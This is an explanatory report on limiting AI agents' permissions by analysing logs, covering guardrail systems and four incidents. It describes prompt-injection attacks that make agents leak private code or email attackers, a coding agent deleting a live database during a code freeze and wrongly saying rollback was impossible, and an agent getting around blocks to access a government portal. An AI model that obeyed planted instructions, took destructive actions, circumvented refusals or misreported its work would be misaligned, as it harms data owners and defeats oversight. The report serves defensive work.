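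Removing the four unused permissions lowered the blast radius to 4/8. Limiting the inputs to the remaining tools doesn't lower it further, because the formula only counts tools. But these limits make the possible harm much smaller, since a planted instruction can no longer make the agent look up other customers or send their details to a stranger.

The main remaining risk is that the agent will do something harmful that the policy allows. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. An attacker who has taken over a customer's email account could send a ticket from it and receive that customer's details, because the new rules rely on the ticket's email address to identify the customer. The company could reduce this risk by making customers sign in before the agent opens their records. But a customer who signs in could still lie about a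 damaged order and get a $99 refund.

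## When is past activity a poor guide?

The support agent's new policy relies mainly on 60 days of activity. A longer log would cover more seasonal work, and better record-keeping would fix missing fields and shared accounts, but even a complete log can be a poor guide. The agent may change after the log ends, or the log may contain mistakes and attacks. One logged tool may allow many actions, and a harmful action may look exactly like an ordinary one.

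### When the agent changes

A log records what an agent did with a particular model, instructions and tools. If the company replaces any of these, the old log may no longer describe what the agent does.

Even a new version of the same developer's model can behave very differently. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured tool use in 7,040 tasks across 20 models. Four of the models made between 13.07 and 13.81 calls per task to tools that act on the current environment, but their calls to look up past records ranged from 0.14 per task for GPT-5.4 to 6.41 for GPT-5.5. If a company removed the rarely used permission to look up past records from an agent running GPT-5.4, many of the agent's calls would be denied after an upgrade to GPT-5.5.

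Models also differ in how often they use high-risk tools. When *AcademiClaw* (2026) gave six models the same tasks, the ratio of commands run to files read varied about tenfold. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which compared models on the same programming problems, GPT-5 went almost straight to writing and checking code, while Qwen3-Coder and the Gemini models spread their work more evenly across the stages. The software around the model seems to matter less. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two kinds of agent software led to similar mixes of tool calls, but changing the model made a larger difference in some environments.

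These studies count calls, but two models can call the same tools at different rates and still need the same permissions. In Luo and colleagues' tests of *PRISM*, success rates and blast radius varied little across four models, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points. That suggests the method works with different models, but it doesn't show that a policy made for one model would suit another.

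The company can check this before an upgrade by running both models on the same past tickets in the sandbox and comparing the permissions they use. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) offers a more general measure of how similarly models choose tools, order their calls and reuse the results. A high score would be reassuring, but two models could be similar overall and still differ in their use of an important permission.

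Changes in an agent's environment can also affect its behaviour. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, the average number of tool-call rounds per task rose from 10.72 to 12.70 when the environment changed, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth affected task. The first few tasks after a change are therefore a poor sample of the agent's normal work.

Past activity can be a poor guide to new kinds of request. *Agent-Sentry*, which learns from past traces which actions to allow, allowed 96.4% of harmless runs when the tasks resembled those it had learned from, but only 64.4% on another set of tasks for the same seven simulated agents. Users in the first set usually stated at least one important detail, such as the account to pay, while those in the second told the agent to find all the details in a file. A different model also produced most of the second set's traces, so the wording may not explain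 the whole drop.

### When to restart the observation period

The old log is still useful after a change because it shows what customers ask for, even if a new model would handle their requests differently.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model | Rerun past tickets in the sandbox, then start a new observation period |
| Agent's instructions | Rerun a sample of tickets; start a new period if the agent uses different permissions |
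| Tool added or replaced | Restart the count for every tool that the new one could replace |
| New kind of task | Keep the old counts, but count the new tasks separately from zero |

If the company changes the model every 90 days and discards the old log each time, it will never have more than 90 days of history. By the rule of three, it then can't rule out that the agent needs an unused permission up to 12 times a year. Rerunning a full year of tickets with the new model largely solves this problem, but the company must keep those tickets, including their personal data, for a year.

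The company also needs a way to handle unfamiliar tasks in the meantime. *PRISM* sorts tasks into roles, each with its own permissions, using only the task's description. If it isn't confident which role fits, it grants the permissions that the two most likely roles share and asks the user to confirm any others. It did this in 6.8% of test sessions. Luo and colleagues expect these requests to become the main burden on people if new kinds of task make up a large share of the work.

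### Mistakes and attacks in the log

Both IAM-PolicyRefiner and AgentGuardian assume that the log they learn from contains no malicious activity. If it does contain harmful calls, they may permit those calls in future.

For example, the teaching assistants in Emma's practice session downloaded files only from the "fall" folder, so IAM-PolicyRefiner limited downloads to that folder. If one of them had also opened the answers in an "exam" folder, the file paths would have had only the class folder in common, and the refined rule would have allowed downloads of any class file, including the exam answers. The tool can't ignore the extra request because it guarantees that the new policy allows every request in the log.

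AgentGuardian's rules on the order of calls have the same weakness. They let one tool follow another if it did so at least once during the trial period, so a single bad trace can add a permitted step.

IAM-PolicyRefiner's developers consider their assumption reasonable because companies often run an application in "shadow mode" before opening it to users. Shadow mode doesn't help with logs from an agent already at work, where anyone can write a ticket, and it doesn't exclude the agent's own mistakes. AgentGuardian learned from 60 tasks. About six of them would contain errors at the rate GPT-4.1 had in the knowledge assistant's tests, and about 36 at the rate of GPT-4o mini, which failed 24 of 40 test tasks. Abaev and colleagues report that errors by smaller models entered the traces and made the resulting policies worse.

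An analyst can remove some errors by discarding failed calls, such as those that use a file name the model made up. But a call to an irrelevant tool may run without any error, so discarding failed calls won't always remove these mistakes.

### Why a frequency filter isn't enough

Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs, either by setting a minimum frequency or by having IT staff review them. A minimum frequency would exclude a bad call that happened only once, but it would also exclude legitimate needs that rarely arise.

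If erasure requests again arrive at random twice a year, 400 days of logs should contain λ = 2 × 400/365, or about 2.19, on average. If the filter keeps only permissions used in at least k tasks, the probability that it drops "delete customer record" is

P(fewer than k requests) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

| Minimum number of tasks | Probability of dropping the deletion permission |
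|---:|---:|
| 1 (no filter) | 11% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 93% |

If the policy kept only permissions used at least three times, the company would usually lose one it needs, but would keep one that the agent had used three times by mistake. No minimum solves this, because the number of uses doesn't show whether they were legitimate.

It is better to use rarity to decide what people should review. The analyst can remove one task from the log, generate the policy again and see whether it becomes narrower. If removing a task would take away permission to download from the exam folder, somebody should read that task's trace. IAM-PolicyRefiner needed at most six seconds per policy on 96 processors, so at that rate repeating this for 1,000 tasks would take up to 100 minutes. The check would miss a mistake that appears in two tasks, because if either one were removed, the other would still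 justify the permission. Removing tasks in small groups would catch some of these cases but take more computing time.

If the reviewer decides that a call was wrong, the analyst should leave it out of the copy of the log used to generate the policy and keep the original for investigators. Reviewing every rare call could take a long time, so the company should start with those that export data, run code or change access rights.

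### Tools that allow many actions

Some tools count as one permission but allow a wide range of actions. A terminal can run almost any program, a browser can operate any website it is signed in to, and a general query tool can read or change many tables. If an agent uses such a tool once for something harmless, the analyst may keep a permission that also covers many harmful actions.

The terminal that *PRISM*'s operations assistant used to search logs could also have changed files or sent them elsewhere. An analyst should therefore list what the terminal's account can read, change and connect to, instead of counting "run terminal command" as one permission.

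Recording the command doesn't always show what it did. Suppose the assistant runs a script called "summarise.py". Records from different places might contain the following:

| Where the record comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The assistant ran "summarise.py", which finished without an error |
| Operating system | The script read a deployment log and a file of passwords, then opened a network connection |
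| Network | The computer sent 4 MB of encrypted data to an address outside the company |

The operating system controls access to files and starts programs, so a record made there can include actions that the agent never reported as tool calls. In their review of earlier work, Abaev and colleagues describe a system called AgentSight that makes this kind of record. It logs activity in the kernel (the core of the operating system) and links it to what the model was trying to do, partly by using a second language model. AgentSight only observes, so the company would still need a separate guardrail to block anything.

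Network records show where the agent sent data and how much, even if the tool's own log is wrong, but encryption usually hides the contents. When an agent uses a browser, operating system and network records may show only that it connected to a shop's website. The company needs the website's own audit log to tell whether the agent read a page or placed an order, and the database's log to see which tables a query reached.

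These records also take more space to store and more work to analyse. One command can open hundreds of files, most of them parts of the program itself, and the analyst has to link the remaining ones to the right agent and task. Agents that can run code are a sensible place to start.

If the records show that an agent uses its terminal only to read deployment logs, a developer can replace the terminal with a "search deployment logs" tool. The operations assistant didn't need its terminal, but other agents may have to run programs that nobody can list in advance. For those agents, the company can keep the terminal in an isolated environment with only the required files and no network access. The agent will then fail at any task that legitimately needs another file or a connection.

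### Harmful actions that look ordinary

An agent can also cause harm with a narrow tool and a permitted input. In one of *Agent-Sentry*'s test environments, users sometimes ask an agent to email Lily White. In other cases, the user only asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted an instruction for it to email her. Because the recipient is the same, a policy that lists permitted addresses must either allow the attack or block the legitimate emails.

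*Agent-Sentry* tracks how the agent reached the action. It records whether each input came from the user's request or the result of an earlier call, and whether the agent copied the value, worked it out or generated it. It also records the order of the tool calls. For example, forwarding an email and deleting an email are both common actions, but a particular agent may rarely do one straight after the other.

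The system checks each action in up to three stages:

1. A statistical model uses 17 measurements, such as the share of inputs from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. The system allows the action below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and sends anything in between to the next stage.
2. The second stage compares important inputs, such as recipients and account numbers, with values from past legitimate runs. It also checks whether new values come from a trusted source. It can allow the action or leave it undecided.
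3. A language model compares any undecided action with the user's request and short extracts from the material the agent read.

In the Lily White attack, her email address came from an untrusted tool result, so the first two stages neither allowed nor blocked the action. The language model then blocked it because the user hadn't asked the agent to email anyone.

### How well did Agent-Sentry work?

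The developers tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs by seven simulated agents and on 670 runs based on tasks that other researchers had written by hand. They also tested a version that replaces the statistical model with rules.

| Test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Larger set, statistical model, new runs | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Larger set, Progent | 97.7% | 69.2% |
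| Smaller set, rules, new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Smaller set, rules, same runs used for learning | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The figures in the last row, which the paper reports in its abstract, are the least useful for predicting performance on new work because the system was tested on runs it had already learned from. The comparison with Progent also depends on how well *Agent-Sentry* adapted Progent's policies to the test.

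Tool order and data origin added less accuracy than these results might suggest. Their main benefits were speed and less dependence on one model. On the larger set, the language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, but with a less carefully written prompt, those figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The full three-stage system needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

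The records of where each input came from can also be wrong, because the agent's own model generates them. The software checks some of these records, for instance by searching the stated source for the value, but the developers say this only reduces the problem. They also acknowledge that attacks designed to resemble ordinary activity can get through.

### What only the purpose can settle

Like Pincer, *Agent-Sentry* trusts the user's request, so it would have particular trouble with the support agent's tickets. If the company instead treated every ticket as untrusted, most of the agent's legitimate inputs would look suspicious. The GitHub and shopping agents in the tests had a milder version of this problem because they often needed details from issues or product listings. *Agent-Sentry* blocked 8.2% of the GitHub agent's harmless runs and 6.3% of the shopping agent's, compared with 0.6%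 of the office assistant's.

Even a perfect record of an action's origin wouldn't show whether the action was right. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

Suppose two customers each report a broken kettle and receive a $40 refund, but only one kettle was really broken. In both tasks, the agent reads the ticket, opens the right customer's record, finds the order and issues the refund. The tool order, data origins and amounts are identical, so we can't tell from any amount of past activity which refund served its purpose.

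The company needs evidence from outside the log, such as the returned kettle or a photo of it. It can also limit how much the agent may refund any one customer per month without approval. An honest customer who receives two broken kettles would then have to wait for an employee to approve the second refund.

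## Would this analysis have helped in real incidents?

The support agent is invented, so a policy that suits it proves little about real agents. Four real incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test. The people involved have described what happened, but not what the agents' logs contained beforehand, so the statements below about what those logs would have shown and whether a guardrail would have worked are inferences.

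| Incident | Permission failure | Would comparing permissions with use have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a live database (July 2025) | Excess standing access | Only a little; the list of permissions was enough to reveal the problem |
| A thief used the Salesloft Drift chat agent's credentials to copy customer data (August 2025) | A needed permission misused | Partly; it could have limited what the thief copied |
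| Researchers got a GitHub workflow to publish private code (July 2026) | A harmful combination | Yes, if the workflow didn't need the private code |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal (June 2026) | Access that nobody had granted | Hardly at all |

### The coding agent that could delete live data

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had worked with it for nine days, and the app's database was also on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The agent then deleted the database, which contained executives' contact details. The Stack quotes Lemkin complaining that this happened during a "code freeze", when nobody should change the software.

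In a post reproduced by NDTV, Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. An agent that is still building an app can use test data, so its standing permission to delete live data was excessive.

Subtracting used permissions from granted ones would probably have missed this. An agent has to write to a database to build an app around it, so nine days of logs almost certainly contained many successful writes. Replit didn't yet separate test data from live data automatically, so the log may not have shown which one each write changed.

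An analyst could have counted deletion as a separate permission and found that the agent had never used it. But by the rule of three, nine days without a deletion is compatible with the agent needing one as often as every three days on average. The list of permissions would have been more useful than the log, because anyone who ranked it by harm on the first day would have put "delete live data" near the top.

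The right guardrail was a separate test database for the agent. Replit began introducing this within days, and it would have prevented the deletion if the agent had no credentials for the live database. Fortune (2025) reports two other changes, a better system for restoring data and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live app. SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, wrote that users previously had no such mode, so the freeze was only an instruction that nothing enforced.

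Lemkin recovered his data, even though the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. An analysis that looks only for excess permissions might have flagged the agent's ability to delete the database, but it would have missed this lack of access.

### The thief who used a chat agent's credentials

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep client and sales records. The connection used OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program use another without a password. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the law firm McDermott's summary of what Salesloft confirmed.

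Between 8 and 18 August, a thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to Google's investigators in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

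The thief used the credentials directly, without going through Drift's language model, so the agent's own traces would have contained nothing unusual, and a gateway in front of its tools would have had no calls to block. Salesforce's logs did record the activity, and they were unaffected when the thief later deleted the export jobs. Larsen and colleagues told customers to check those logs for Drift's logins and queries.

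Before August, a customer could have used the same logs to see which types of record Drift read. The thief took support cases, accounts, user details and sales opportunities. Larsen and colleagues don't list the permissions that customers had granted, so we can't tell how much of this access was excess. If Drift had never opened a support case at one company, removing its permission to read them would have protected any passwords that people had written in their cases. A company that had stopped using Drift but left it connected would have seen no activity and could have removed the connection.

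But Drift presumably needed some of these records for its work, and for those the company would have had to limit how anyone could use the tokens:

- **Location.** Salesforce could have accepted the tokens only from the network addresses that Drift normally used. Some of the thief's connections came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so this would probably have stopped at least those.
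- **Amount.** A chat agent mostly looks up one visitor at a time, so a company could have set a limit far below what the thief exported. Even at 500 records an hour, however, a thief could copy 120,000 in ten days, so the limit would have needed an alarm as well.
- **Age.** If the intruders took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Monthly replacement would have made them useless, provided that it included the refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. The thief had stolen both kinds.

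One narrow permission did limit the damage. The thief also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the thief could reach only the accounts at each company that someone had specifically connected to Drift. If the email connection had covered every employee by default, the thief could have read far more.

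### The workflow that could read private code and post in public

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets programmers describe routine jobs in ordinary language and have an agent carry them out. For example, an agent can read issues, the bug reports and requests people post about a project. On 7 July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an outsider could exploit this by posting one issue in a public project, as SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports. The agent followed instructions in the issue, read a private repository (a project's stored code) and published the contents in a public comment.

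To do this, the agent had to be able to read what outsiders write, read private code and post in public. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on agents that help build and test software, describes the same combination and explains that such agents inherit their privileges from the workflow they run in. A company may therefore end up with a dangerous combination of abilities without anyone having chosen it.

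The accounts disagree about what was at fault. SiliconANGLE describes a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. For log analysis, what matters is whether the workflow needed the private code. This was a demonstration, so we have to imagine the earlier logs:

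| | Workflow that needs only public code | Workflow that needs private code to answer public issues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier logs | No reads of private repositories | Many private reads, often followed by public comments |
| Guardrail | Remove access to private repositories | Require approval for any public comment after a private read |
| Would it have stopped the leak? | Yes | Only if the approver noticed the private material |

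In the first case, subtracting the permissions the agent used from those it was granted would have worked, and the company could have removed the excess without losing anything. In the second, the agent's past activity would have made the leak look normal. AgentGuardian, for example, would have learned to permit posting a public comment after reading private data.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma's researchers say the flaw has no fix in code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but a company can still remove its agent's access to private code. The agent might then follow the same instructions, but it would have no private code to publish.

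A company can also test its own workflow without risking real code. It can put a marker phrase in a private test repository, post an issue that asks for the phrase, and see whether it appears in public. If it does, the company should change the permissions and repeat the test.

### The agent that opened files without permission

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicines. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

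OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

Comparing granted permissions with used ones would have revealed little here. The agent presumably had a permission such as "use the web", and its logs would have shown it doing so constantly. The non-public files couldn't have appeared in G minus U, because nobody had granted access to them. The problem was in U minus G, the actions that the agent took without permission.

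Even that difference is hard to calculate from one organisation's records. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent had probably made an ordinary, successful web request. Only Services Australia's rules made the files off limits, and OpenAI's logs wouldn't normally include another organisation's rules.

The refusals were a better clue. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had been blocked and had found a way around the blocks. A company can search its logs for a series of refusals followed by a success through another route. OpenAI found the incident in its own records, but only on 11 August, in a review of past activity.

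Containment would have been more useful than a comparison of permissions, although some forms of it would have worked better than others:

| Limit on the agent | Would it have stopped the access? |
|---|---|
| Only websites on an approved list | Perhaps not, because a portal of medical statistics suits the task and could well have been on the list |
| Only saved copies of public pages | Yes, because a saved copy can't make the real server do anything |
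| Stop and ask a person after a refusal | Probably, if the software recognised the refusal |
| An alarm for unusual web activity | Only if somebody reacted in time |

Saved copies are the safest option, but they may be out of date, and the agent can't use them to search a live database. A research agent that needs current figures has to contact real websites, so the remaining protection is the website's own access check.

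A working check would have stopped the agent whatever OpenAI allowed it to do. The hacked portal was an old system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to move to a newer platform. The government has also ordered a review of all its systems by March 2027 to find settings that agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Other organisations have the same problem, because studying their own agents' logs doesn't let them remove permissions from somebody else's agent.

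### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Published incidents are few and aren't a random sample of what agents do. Lemkin complained in public, but another customer might have restored the data and said nothing. The AI Incident Database, which lists the Replit deletion on its *SaaStr* page, depends on published reports, so it can't include incidents that stay private. Noma sells protection for AI systems and chose a demonstration that worked.

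Companies also decide what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims of such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to make reporting compulsory, but it didn't publish the findings of its review of the Medicare incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

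Somebody also has to notice an incident before anyone can disclose it. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That result is reassuring only to the extent that the search could detect such cases.

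Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how often tighter permissions prevent harm. If three of every four agents involved in incidents were overprivileged, but so were three of every four agents without incidents, we would have no evidence that the excess permissions made a difference. We would also need to know how often guardrails stop an attack, and a company may not notice when one does.

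The four cases are still useful for finding weaknesses in the method. They show that an agent may regularly use the permission that later causes the damage, that a thief may bypass the agent, and that the agent may reach something that isn't on its list of permissions. One case of each type isn't enough to estimate how common the types are.

### Measurements before and after

The best evidence would be a company's count of harmful actions before and after it tightened its agents' permissions, but none of these four incidents provides one. The accounts of Replit's and OpenAI's new safeguards describe the changes, but not how often the companies' agents caused harm before and after them.

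The closest thing to a comparison is how quickly OpenAI gave notice in two cases. It contacted Services Australia 12 weeks after its agent had accessed the portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity. He said this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. This is the company's own account of only two cases, and it's not clear whether the 48 hours began with the access or its discovery. Faster notice also doesn't show that agents' permissions are tighter.

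Measuring whether a tighter policy reduces serious harm would take many tasks because such harm is rare. Suppose an agent causes serious harm once in every 100,000 tasks, and the company then tightens its policy. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 tasks without harm to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. At the support agent's pace, this would take 49 years. A company with 50 such agents could do it in about a year, if it already knew the old rate and nothing else changed.

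Planted tests are quicker. The company could run copies of its agents under the old and new policies, give both the same 200 harmful tickets, and count how many succeed and how many ordinary tasks each policy blocks. The test would cover only attacks that the testers had thought of. For example, testing Drift's answers to website visitors would not have revealed that its tokens still worked for a thief.
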